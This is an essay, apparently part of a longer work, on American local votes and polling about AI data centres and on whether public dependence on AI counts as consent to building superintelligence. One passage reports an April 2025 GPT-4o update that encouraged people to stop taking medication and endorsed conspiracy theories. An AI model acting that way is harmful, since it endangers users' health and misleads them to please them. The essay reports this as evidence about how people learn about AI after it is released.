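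When Harwood voted on data centres, a $3 billion one was already going up nearby, and the measure would not have applied to it. But a refusal might have cost the town money. Thornton and Ford's *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres* (2026) quotes a councillor who feared that the developer, Applied Digital, would respond by trying to remove its site from the town. Blueconomy's *Harwood, l’unica città americana che ha detto sì ai data center* (2026) puts the expected property tax at $1.65 million a year, six times the town's entire property-tax income in 2024. That is about $1,750 a year for each resident.

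The mayor and the local chamber of commerce campaigned against the measure, so it is hard to tell how much the money mattered. The measure's main supporter, Michael Swartz, also blamed the ballot wording, saying that "even I would've voted no". Still, a resident of forty years gave the kind of reason that a theory of dependence predicts. He supported the data centre because he thought it was good for the town, not because he liked AI, and he did so after the electricity cooperative told him that it would not raise his bills.

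Another reason for accepting the project, according to the mayor, Blake Hankey, was that the neighbouring city of Fargo would otherwise have got it. Harwood would then have had a data centre nearby and none of the tax revenue. Two towns in this position face the same dilemma as the parents who bought chatbot subscriptions, and each may accept a project that both would prefer nobody built. A town's approval is therefore weak evidence of what its voters would choose for the whole state.

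Work on a $6.6 billion data centre in Clarksville, Arkansas, was well under way when the town voted on 1 December. Voters decided whether the town could issue bonds for the project and cut the project's property tax by 65% for 30 years. About 65% voted in favour, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). The developer, Serverfarm, must repay the bonds, so the vote was mainly about the tax cut.

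Only 1,006 people in a town of about 9,000 voted. Serverfarm had given $150,000 to the local schools and opened an office there, and a state legislator promised more than 200 permanent jobs. Debra Hobbs, who helped force the vote, thought the company's spending had won people over. She also said that many residents hadn't known about the project until construction began, a small-scale example of Collingridge's dilemma.

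In both towns a project had started and the benefits had become easy to picture. That fits the idea that a town resists less once building has begun, though this is difficult to test with two votes. Port Washington, Wisconsin, the site of a large campus for OpenAI and Oracle, went the other way in April. Its residents chose, by 66% to 34%, to give themselves a vote on any future tax district with costs above $10 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

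### Places that already have data centres

Even before the national mood changed, people in northern Virginia were less favourable towards data centres than other Virginians were, although Loudoun County, in that region, relies on the taxes data centres pay. This suggests that jobs and tax income don't make people like data centres.

In a 2023 poll, 69% of Virginia voters said they would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community. The share ranged from 58% in the outer suburbs of northern Virginia to 79% in the west, where there were few data centres and people wanted jobs (Cardinal News, 2026). In a VCU Wilder School poll in the winter of 2024–25, 40% of northern Virginians supported allowing more data centres in the state and 46% opposed it, while 52% in the west were in favour.

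By March 2026, only 35% of Virginia's voters were comfortable with a new data centre nearby, as Halper, Clement and colleagues report in *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers*. Majorities in every region were uncomfortable. Opinion had become more alike across regions because places without data centres had turned against them, not because places with them had become more accepting.

Loudoun's voters also seemed unaware of much of their benefit, which would limit how much support it could win. The county has cut its property tax rate by 30% over the past decade, yet 51% of Loudoun respondents in the same poll said data centres were making their tax bills worse. Only 25% thought they had a good effect on property tax rates. The poll reached 160 people in Loudoun, so these figures could be off by about 8 points. Rising house prices may explain some of the complaint, because a lower rate on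 a more expensive house can produce a larger bill.

In spring 2026, after years of lawsuits, the elected board of neighbouring Prince William County did stop defending a plan for as many as 37 more data centres on the edge of a Civil War battlefield. The county already has 77, the third most of any American county, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans don’t want an AI data centre next door*.

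Outside Virginia, having data centres in a county seems to make little difference to opinion of them. Global Strategy Group found that people in counties with existing data centres viewed them much as Americans in general did. People in rural counties with a public fight over a data centre were more hostile, with 34% favourable and 46% unfavourable, compared with 39% and 35% nationally. The fights may have turned people against data centres, or they may have started where people were already hostile. In Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), a researcher describes an October poll in which 55% of Ohioans opposed local data centres, with little difference between cities, suburbs and farming areas.

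In a November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, nearly two thirds expected a large data centre to bring long-term jobs and economic growth to their area. But the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that expectations about quality of life were nearly three times as important to people's support as any other factor measured, including jobs and electricity prices.

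Opinion of data centres has since worsened quickly. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that support for building them locally fell from 51% of voters in March 2025 to about 25% in April 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) found that the share of adults who think they are mostly bad for local jobs rose from 15% in January to 24% by August.

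### What local support would cost

Larger and more visible payments might still change people's minds. In June 2026 the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked Americans who did not support a local data centre how large a one-time tax rebate for every resident would have to be for them to say they supported one. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% said it would take more than $1 million. The median rose to $50,000 among those with household incomes above $150,000.

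By these figures, a company could buy majority support for a data centre. About 17% of the 3,200 people surveyed already supported a local one. If half of the other 83% would change their minds for $10,000 or less, payments would raise support by about 41 points, to about 58%. In a typical county the payments would total $240 million, a large sum for a county government but under 4% of the cost of Clarksville's data centre.

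Harwood's expected tax income would reach $10,000 for each resident in about six years, so the town's vote roughly fits the survey results. The comparison is loose, because Harwood's money goes to the town and not to individuals, and people answering a survey don't have to live beside the building. But it suggests why tax income has won so few votes elsewhere. Few towns will receive as much per resident as Harwood, and a large county spreads the benefit across hundreds of thousands of people.

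This also matters for proposals to give every citizen a share of AI's profits. People would notice a yearly cheque of the size Sam Altman imagined far more easily than a lower tax rate. But the 22% who would want over $1 million may have no realistic price.

### Cancelled projects and continued building

Local opposition has stopped many data center projects even without a ballot. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. In June, The Economist put the value of blocked projects at nearly $100 billion. The research service Heatmap Pro estimates that companies cancelled at least $260 billion of projects in the first nine months of 2026 after sustained local opposition, about half of it between July and September (Random Lengths News, *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion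 in 2026*, 2026).

The totals differ partly because some include delays and others count only cancellations. They also rely on company announcements, and companies announce many more data centres than they build. Heatmap Pro found that only about 60% of projects disclose a planned investment, so its total is probably too low.

Companies are still building at close to record speed. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), an analysis of satellite images, finds that data centres under construction will draw 58 gigawatts, nearly as much as the 65 gigawatts drawn by those already operating. Construction starts fell by 28% between spring and summer 2026, but October was the second-busiest month on record. A company that one town turns away can often build in another, and limits passed in November mostly don't affect projects already approved.

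State governments could make that harder. Nine states have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or already imposed a pause on data centres, and Cleanview estimates that those states hold 41% of planned US data-centre capacity. Most of the pledges would affect only projects that haven't begun.

Restrictions can also win some support within the industry. National Law Review's lawyers advise clients that limits on new construction make existing data centres more valuable, since their owners face less competition and can charge higher rents. A freeze would still hurt builders and chipmakers, but it could give owners of finished data centres a reason to defend it. The process Pierson described, in which a policy creates its own defenders, can therefore protect restrictions as well as benefits.

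Ohio may soon hold a better test of whether the promise of jobs and taxes can change a vote. The group Conserve Ohio wants a statewide ballot in 2027 on banning data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. Ohio has more than 200 projects planned or under construction. A state ban would remove each town's fear of losing a project to a neighbouring town, but not the fear of losing it to another state, such as Indiana. In mid-November an organiser estimated that the group had about 150,000 signatures. It needs roughly 459,000, up from about 413,000 because of high turnout in the governor's election.

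## Whether support that grows from dependence counts as consent

Ohio may hold a statewide vote on data centres, but no government has put superintelligence to a vote. Anyone who thinks the public has agreed to superintelligence must therefore infer that from something else, such as the popularity of chatbots or the lack of a ban. Philosophers have argued about inferences like this for more than three centuries, mostly over whether people consent to a government by living under it.

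### What consent requires

A patient who signs a consent form for knee surgery lets the surgeon do something that would otherwise be an assault. The American philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), defines consent in similar terms, as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act, and committing the consenter not to interfere.

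A patient's signature on a surgical consent form is valid only under certain conditions. It covers surgery on her left knee but not her right. She must be told what the surgeon will do and what could go wrong. She must sign voluntarily, and she can withdraw her consent until the anaesthetic takes effect.

In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), Simmons adds that the person consenting must be competent and that what they consent to must be acceptable. Most legal systems refuse to enforce an agreement to become a slave or to be killed. Both requirements matter for superintelligence. Children would share its risks without being competent to agree to them. If the researchers who fear it could cause extinction are right, it is doubtful that any majority could accept that risk on everyone else's behalf.

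Consent is an act, so an attitude of approval is not enough. If a woman's neighbour takes her car without asking, she has not consented, even if she would happily have lent it. Polls measure approval, so even if 90% of people told pollsters they liked the idea of superintelligence, that would only be evidence that they would agree if asked.

A whole public can't consent as a patient does, because some people will always refuse. Simmons describes how early consent theorists ran into this problem because they held that a government had authority only over people who had personally agreed to it, so one refusal could make it illegitimate. Several of them avoided the problem by counting merely living in a country as agreement. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for "strong public buy-in", which leaves room for dissenters. The conditions for consent are still useful for judging whether a majority's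 agreement should count.

### The traveller and the sleeping passenger

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* that only a person's own consent could subject them to a government. Because hardly anyone in the 1680s had expressly consented, he held that people could also consent tacitly, through their conduct. Anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or is "barely travelling freely on the highway" has, in his view, tacitly agreed to obey its laws. The claim that people consent to AI by using it also infers agreement from conduct.

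Locke's text supports that claim less than it seems to. He says the traveller's obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment", so a person who leaves is free of it. He also says that enjoying a country's protection doesn't make anyone a member of it, and that only an express promise does. So a chatbot user who consented in Locke's sense would have accepted the company's rules only for as long as she used the chatbot. She would not have accepted superintelligence, which would go on affecting her after she closed her account.

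In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume argued that conduct implies consent only when a person thinks the matter depends on their choice. Most people believe they were born owing allegiance to their government, so they don't consent to it by staying in the country. Likewise, people who ask a chatbot for a recipe don't think they are deciding whether a company may build superintelligence.

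Hume argued that a poor worker who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day has no free choice to leave the country. He compared claiming otherwise to saying that a man on a ship consents to the captain's rule, "though he was carried on board while asleep" and would drown if he left. Most chatbot users aren't in that position, since they can stop with only some inconvenience. But if a company built superintelligence, everyone would be in the same position as the man on the ship, including people who had never used a chatbot.

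Hume's best example of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. A firm that studies an AI contract before signing is in much the same position with respect to that contract.

### When silence or conduct counts

Simmons thinks that silence can be real consent. In his example, the chairman of a company tells the board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has agreed. He lists five conditions that make this work:

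- The members know that the chairman is asking for their agreement.
- They have a reasonable time to object, and know how.
- They know when that time ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting won't do them serious harm.

If a chairman asked objectors to show their dissent by cutting off an arm, the members' silence would not count as consent. But a member who stays silent merely because speaking up makes them nervous has still consented.

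Neither using a chatbot nor not protesting meets the first three conditions for consent to superintelligence, because nobody has asked for that consent, opened a period for objections or said when it closes. Dependence affects the last two conditions, which require that objecting be easy and safe. Most people can object to superintelligence easily and safely now, but they couldn't if it meant losing their livelihood.

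Conduct can also suggest agreement without being agreement, and Simmons thinks political theorists have often confused the two. Conduct may show that a person would have agreed if asked, but pollsters have asked about superintelligence, and most Americans say no or not yet. It may also make no sense unless the person is ready to agree, as when someone argues at length that only an idiot would refuse. Using a chatbot doesn't show that readiness, because a person can want help with letters and still oppose superintelligence.

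Accepting a benefit can also bind people as if they had agreed. Someone who joins a baseball game arguably has to accept the umpire's decisions, though she never promised to. The reason is fairness to the other players, who have accepted those decisions too. By the same reasoning, someone who uses a chatbot for free might owe its maker something, such as following the terms of use, but hardly support for the maker's next project.

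Simmons requires people to intend their consent. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought this too strict, and *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* gives his example of a notice telling visitors that everyone who enters a park must follow certain rules. A visitor who reads it and goes in may be thinking only of enjoying the park, but it seems she has accepted the rules. Similarly, on Raz's view, a user who has read an AI company's terms of use is bound by them. But accepting the terms doesn't give the company permission for things they don't cover, just as accepting park rules about litter and dogs doesn't give the owner permission to build a chemical works next door.

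Some philosophers would give conduct more weight. Michael Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that evidence can overturn. If a tenant keeps paying rent after the lease runs out, the landlord can presume the tenant accepts the old terms until the tenant says otherwise. On this view, a company could presume that its users accept the product, but it could not keep presuming that they accept superintelligence once polls had shown that most Americans don't.

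Matej Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. This definition is more favorable to AI companies, because most people who oppose superintelligence in polls do nothing about it. But voters rank AI low among their concerns, and many may be silent because they haven't thought about the question, so their silence is weak evidence of their views.

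### Information and pressure

Sigal Samuel's 2024 Vox article argues against the claim that "our use is our consent". Samuel says that consent normally means informed consent, and that much of the public doesn't know about AI's downsides, such as energy use that has led Google and Microsoft to retreat from their climate pledges. People also use technologies they would rather avoid. Samuel, for example, is on X only because journalists are expected to be. Samuel adds that even if using a particular AI system were consent to that system, it would not be consent to building artificial general intelligence (AGI).

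The last argument is the strongest, because it holds even for a user who knows everything about chatbots and feels no pressure to use them. But the line it draws is less sharp than Samuel suggests. Samuel contrasts AGI with narrow AI, built for one task such as translation, but a modern chatbot does thousands of tasks, and companies use the revenue from it to develop its successors. A subscriber therefore helps pay for the pursuit of superintelligence. That may make her partly responsible for the pursuit, but it doesn't authorise it, just as an airline still needs planning permission for a runway that its passengers help pay for.

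Samuel's point about pressure needs a test for how much pressure is too much. In *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008), Serena Olsaretti holds that people are responsible for their choices only if they make them voluntarily. In her view, a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because they have no alternative that is acceptable by an objective standard of well-being.

Ben Colburn (2008), in an article also called *The Concept of Voluntariness*, recounts Olsaretti's two examples. Daisy wants to leave her city, and nobody stops her, but she stays because she would die in the surrounding desert. She does not stay voluntarily. Wendy's city has a fence that nobody can cross, but she stays voluntarily because she likes it there and would stay anyway. A choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because she has no decent alternative. A voter who depends on AI but would have supported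 its development anyway is like Wendy, so her vote is voluntary.

Colburn adds that an alternative is unacceptable only if it threatens serious harm, which can include harm to people whose welfare the chooser treats as her own, such as her children. An option doesn't become unacceptable just because another is far better. By this standard Samuel is probably on X voluntarily, since a journalist can work without it, and most of the parents in the chatbot experiment probably chose voluntarily too. Pressure of this kind is a good reason not to infer approval from people's choices, but it doesn't make the choices involuntary. An employee who must use AI or lose the only job in town is in a situation closer to Daisy's.

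Whether a choice is voluntary depends on the chooser's beliefs as well as the facts. In another of Colburn's examples, a robber points an empty gun at Hilda, a bank manager, and she opens the safe. She does not act voluntarily, because she doesn't know she has an acceptable alternative. Olsaretti called Colburn's first objection, about belief, "entirely well-taken". It follows that a voter who opposes a freeze only because she falsely believes it would ruin her family does not vote voluntarily.

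In *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, the economist Anthony de Jasay objects that Olsaretti's account allows people to be forced when nobody is forcing them. A gunman coerces his victim, while a worker who accepts a low wage because he has no better offer faces only his circumstances. If circumstances can make a choice involuntary, many ordinary contracts are in doubt. But Olsaretti is asking who should bear the costs of a choice, and a contract can be valid even if it would be unfair to leave the worker with all of them. Similarly, election officials should count the vote of someone who had no acceptable alternative, but it would be unfair to tell her afterwards that she had agreed to whatever happened.

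A simpler test is whether people can withdraw their consent. A chatbot user can withdraw whatever consent she gave by closing her account, but no individual could opt out of superintelligence. The public as a whole could do so only while someone was still able to switch it off.

### The case for counting support that follows use

The best argument for counting support that grows from dependence as consent is that people learn about AI by using it. Before 2022 most people's ideas about AI came from films. A person who has used it for years has seen it save an afternoon's work and also make up a legal case, so her opinion should count for more than the one she had before.

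Mass use also reveals things that experts miss. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) recall an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI had not identified the problem beforehand, but users complained online and the company reversed the update about a week later. On this evidence, people who have lived with AI understand it better than people polled about it in advance.

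The argument is largely right for chatbots, and it counts against Samuel's view that people mostly use AI in ignorance. But it has limits even for chatbots. Dai and colleagues point out that social media picks up problems that make popular posts and can miss failures that affect few people. Daily users in the Rutgers survey also did no better than chance at judging statements about AI.

The argument is weaker for superintelligence, because people can only learn from a system that exists. If the first serious failure were irreversible, people would learn from it too late. Someone who remembers the April update might also conclude that AI companies release systems before understanding them, which is a reason to be more careful with the next one.

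Another defence is that everyone's preferences form in circumstances they didn't choose. Miners tend to support coal, and farmers tend to support farm subsidies. If a data-centre electrician's support for AI doesn't count because her wages depend on it, an illustrator's opposition shouldn't count either, because AI threatens his. That rule would invalidate every election, so support isn't disqualified just because it grew out of dependence.

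Defenders of AI also point out that nobody voted on electricity or cars. Hume made a similar point about government. He called consent its "best and most sacred" foundation, but thought it so rare that governments must have some other foundation as well. He also wrote that people ruled by a family that took power by force eventually "willingly consent", because they think long possession has given it a right to rule. A public that had grown up with AI might accept it in the same way, and perhaps nobody should object.

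But electricity and cars spread without consent, so their history doesn't show that their users consented to whatever came next. Samuel replies that earlier inventions didn't threaten to wipe out humanity. When weapons did pose such a threat, governments negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. This reply won't convince people who think superintelligence is just another invention, so the disagreement about consent is partly about danger.

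The third defence is that elected governments have left companies free to pursue superintelligence. Voters elect representatives so that they don't have to decide everything themselves, and governments can act against AI companies when they want to, as Donald Trump showed by removing Claude from the Pentagon during a war. The companies' freedom therefore arguably has the public's authority.

This argument would be strong if a legislature had debated the question and voted to go ahead. Such a vote would come closer to public agreement than any number of subscriptions, even if some members voted with data-centre jobs in mind. But in most countries the law allows whatever it doesn't forbid, so companies haven't needed such a vote. Permission by default works well for toasters, because a bad toaster harms few people and shops can recall it. *AGI and Democracy* (Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, Ash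 Center, 2024) argues that AGI could disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier innovation, so its makers need "a democratic greenlight" as well as safety rules.

### Reasons that don't depend on consent

Suppose a blind man has an AI system read his letters aloud. By using it, he authorises nothing beyond that service, but taking it away would hurt him, and a government would be wrong to ignore that. Consent concerns who has the right to decide, while the harm to him bears on what they should decide. Many arguments about dependence confuse the two. His reliance is a strong reason not to withdraw the system, but hardly a reason not to freeze further AI development.

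Wages and savings matter too, but governments shouldn't give every kind of reliance the same weight. If they never restricted a product that people had come to depend on, companies would profit from creating dependence as fast as possible, which is how Uber became "too big to ban". Governments could protect the people who rely on a product without protecting the company's expected profits. An investor who bought AI shares knowing that governments might restrict the industry accepted that risk, but a blind man who uses AI to read his post did not.

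Steele (1996) states the standard doctrine that a decision should take account only of costs it can still avoid, which always lie in the future. Suppose a company has spent $4 billion on a data centre and needs $2 billion more to finish it. If AI development continues, the finished centre will be worth $5 billion, so finishing it gains $3 billion. Under a freeze it will be worth only $1.5 billion, less than the cost of finishing it, so the company should abandon it. The freeze therefore costs the company $3 billion. The $4 billion is gone either way, so a politician who says that a freeze would waste it is mistaken.

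Some philosophers think the past deserves a little weight. Thomas Kelly's *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) argues that honouring sunk costs can be rational. In one of his examples, quoted in *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), people have made significant sacrifices for a worthwhile goal, and we may reasonably prefer that those sacrifices not be in vain. A family whose daughter died during a medical trial might want the doctors to complete it so that she did not die in vain, apart from any benefit to other patients.

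Similarly, the abstract of *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) accepts that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but denies that past investments are sunk if later choices can still change their significance. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) makes the more practical argument that sticking to past decisions creates stability. A county that approves a data centre and then forbids it a year later will find it harder to get anyone to build a hospital.

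Kelly's argument gives only limited support for pressing on towards superintelligence. The investors hoped for profit, and a loss is a normal risk of investing. Some people, such as workers who lost their jobs to AI, have made real sacrifices, but not for the sake of superintelligence, and they may not want it built to honour them. In *Sunk Costs* (2004), a blog post about Kelly's paper, the philosopher Brian Weatherson doubted that we can tell which past actions deserve redeeming. Existing AI can also make past work worthwhile if it helps doctors or teachers, and a catastrophe would waste that work more completely than a freeze would.

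### Telling habit from the cost of change

People often prefer what they have because they have it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, in which one group had reliable power and the other had frequent cuts at lower prices. The survey offered both groups six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the first group chose what they already had, and 6% chose what the other group had. Of the second group, 58% chose to keep what they had, and 6% chose the reliable service. If people adapt to AI in the same way, strong support for it in 2035 might be weak evidence that adopting it was a good idea.

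Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test to separate status quo bias from good reasons for leaving things alone. When someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad, we ask whether changing it the other way would be bad too. If they say yes, they need to explain why the present amount is better than both a little less and a little more. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

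Many Americans seem to face this challenge over AI. Someone who opposes both withdrawing chatbots and building more powerful systems has to explain why today's AI is about right. Bostrom and Ord accept two kinds of answer that fit this case. One is transition costs. America might be better off with the metric system, but switching would be expensive, and withdrawing chatbots would also have transition costs. The other is risk, when a change offers modest gains and possibly enormous losses, which is how many researchers see superintelligence.

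So a person can reject both changes without being biased. But anyone who argues from risk also has to consider that uncertain changes can turn out better than anyone expected. AI might cure diseases that nobody is close to curing now. Bostrom and Ord, who were defending the enhancement of human intelligence, think people neglect such gains because losses are easier to imagine. They also say the test is less conclusive when the change is very large, as the move to superintelligence would be.

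A second version, the double reversal test, removes the burdens of change from the comparison. In Bostrom and Ord's story, a poison in the water supply is about to dull everyone's mind, and doctors use gene therapy to offset the effect. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent that. If so, it is hard to argue that greater intelligence would have been bad.

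The same device can show why people want to keep AI. Suppose an accident disabled every chatbot for ten years, and in that time firms rehired staff, pupils learned to write essays again, and everybody adjusted. Engineers can now turn the chatbots back on. People who would want them back value chatbots for what they do. People who oppose withdrawal today but wouldn't want them back are mainly avoiding the cost of change. In the insurer's formula, the accident sets C to zero. The cost of change is a good reason not to withdraw chatbots, but people who have no other reason are locked in, and their support should not count as approval. A pollster could ask people now whether they would want the chatbots back after such an accident.

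### Three people

The conduct of the school secretary, the electrician and the retired teacher meets some of the conditions for consent, but only for consent to what each is doing.

| | Secretary | Electrician | Retired teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the conduct covers | Using a chatbot | Doing a job for pay | Investing savings |
| Information | Knows the product well | Knows the job well | May not know she owns AI shares |
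| Voluntary? | Yes | Yes, if she could find other work | Yes |
| Can withdraw? | At any time | By changing jobs, at a cost | By moving her savings |
| Agrees to superintelligence? | No | No | No |

A vote against a freeze would be a different matter, because it would be an act directed at the right question.

The secretary's vote is easy to assess. A freeze would take little from him, so he is under hardly any pressure. If he votes against it after thinking about the risks, his vote should count in full. The danger is that he votes on a false belief, for example because a company told him a freeze meant losing the chatbot.

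If the building boom continues, the electrician votes against a freeze because it would cost her $11,500 over five years, or about $2,300 a year. That loss is painful, but it probably falls short of the serious harm Colburn has in mind, so her vote is voluntary. Her wages are a legitimate reason, and her vote counts even if she fears superintelligence. But it would be wrong to report her vote as evidence that she thinks superintelligence is safe.

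Her position changes if losing the work would cost her the house and she has no other prospects. Then she is like Daisy, and her vote shows only that she had no other option. It also changes if she votes no because she believes David Sacks's exaggerated claim that stopping progress in AI would amount to halting the American economy. Then she is like Hilda, giving in to a threat much smaller than she believed.

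The teacher's main difficulty is that she doesn't know what she owns. About $25,000 of her savings is in seven technology companies, and if a freeze halved their share prices, she would lose about $12,500 that she can't go back to work to replace. But unlike the electrician, she can reduce her exposure before any vote by moving to another fund. If she learns what she owns and keeps it, her choice is some evidence of her attitude to risk. Moving costs little only while few people do it, because if millions of savers tried to sell together, prices would fall before most of them got out.

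### What a fair question would need

The public would have to answer a question about a freeze separately from any question about withdrawal, as the Swiss did with nuclear power in 1990. If a single question about "stopping AI" combined the two, nobody could tell what people thought of each.

Voters would also need a guarantee that existing tools would stay available, preferably in a law passed before the vote, so that no company could credibly tell its users otherwise. The law would need an exception for any existing system that proved dangerous, and it would have to specify who would pay for free chatbots if a freeze drove investors away. Governments might have to provide a basic service for everyone, much as South Korea plans to.

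People who would lose income need enough help to make refusal a real option. Karl Widerquist opens *The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade* with Milo Minderbinder, the profiteer in *Catch-22*, who charges so much for food that the soldiers must give him all their pay or starve. Milo insists that they have a choice. Widerquist argues that trade is voluntary only if people have an acceptable alternative, and that a guaranteed basic income is the best way to provide one in a modern economy.

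This gives a test for schemes that pay citizens out of AI profits, such as Sam Altman's. People would find it easier to vote for a freeze if the payment arrived however they voted, and harder if a freeze would shrink it.

Temporary help would cost much less than a basic income. On Furman's estimate, about half a million Americans owe their jobs to the AI boom. Paying each of them $60,000 for a year would cost $30 billion, less than 4% of what companies spend annually on data centres and their equipment. The help should make up for losses without rewarding people for voting yes. Fairness would also require similar help for people who lose their jobs if development continues, because an office clerk who fears replacement is under pressure too.

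Finally, the public needs a chance to answer again, because opinions formed in 2027, for or against, might look foolish by 2030. A freeze would be easier to reverse than a decision to allow superintelligence, which a country might never be able to undo. Still, a country that lifted a freeze might already have fallen behind its rivals, and it could not bring back people who died of diseases that better AI would have cured. The risk that allowing superintelligence is irreversible is a reason to require more than a bare majority, and more than one vote, before building it. Sweden has a similar rule for changing its constitution. Parliament must pass the same text twice, with a general election in between.
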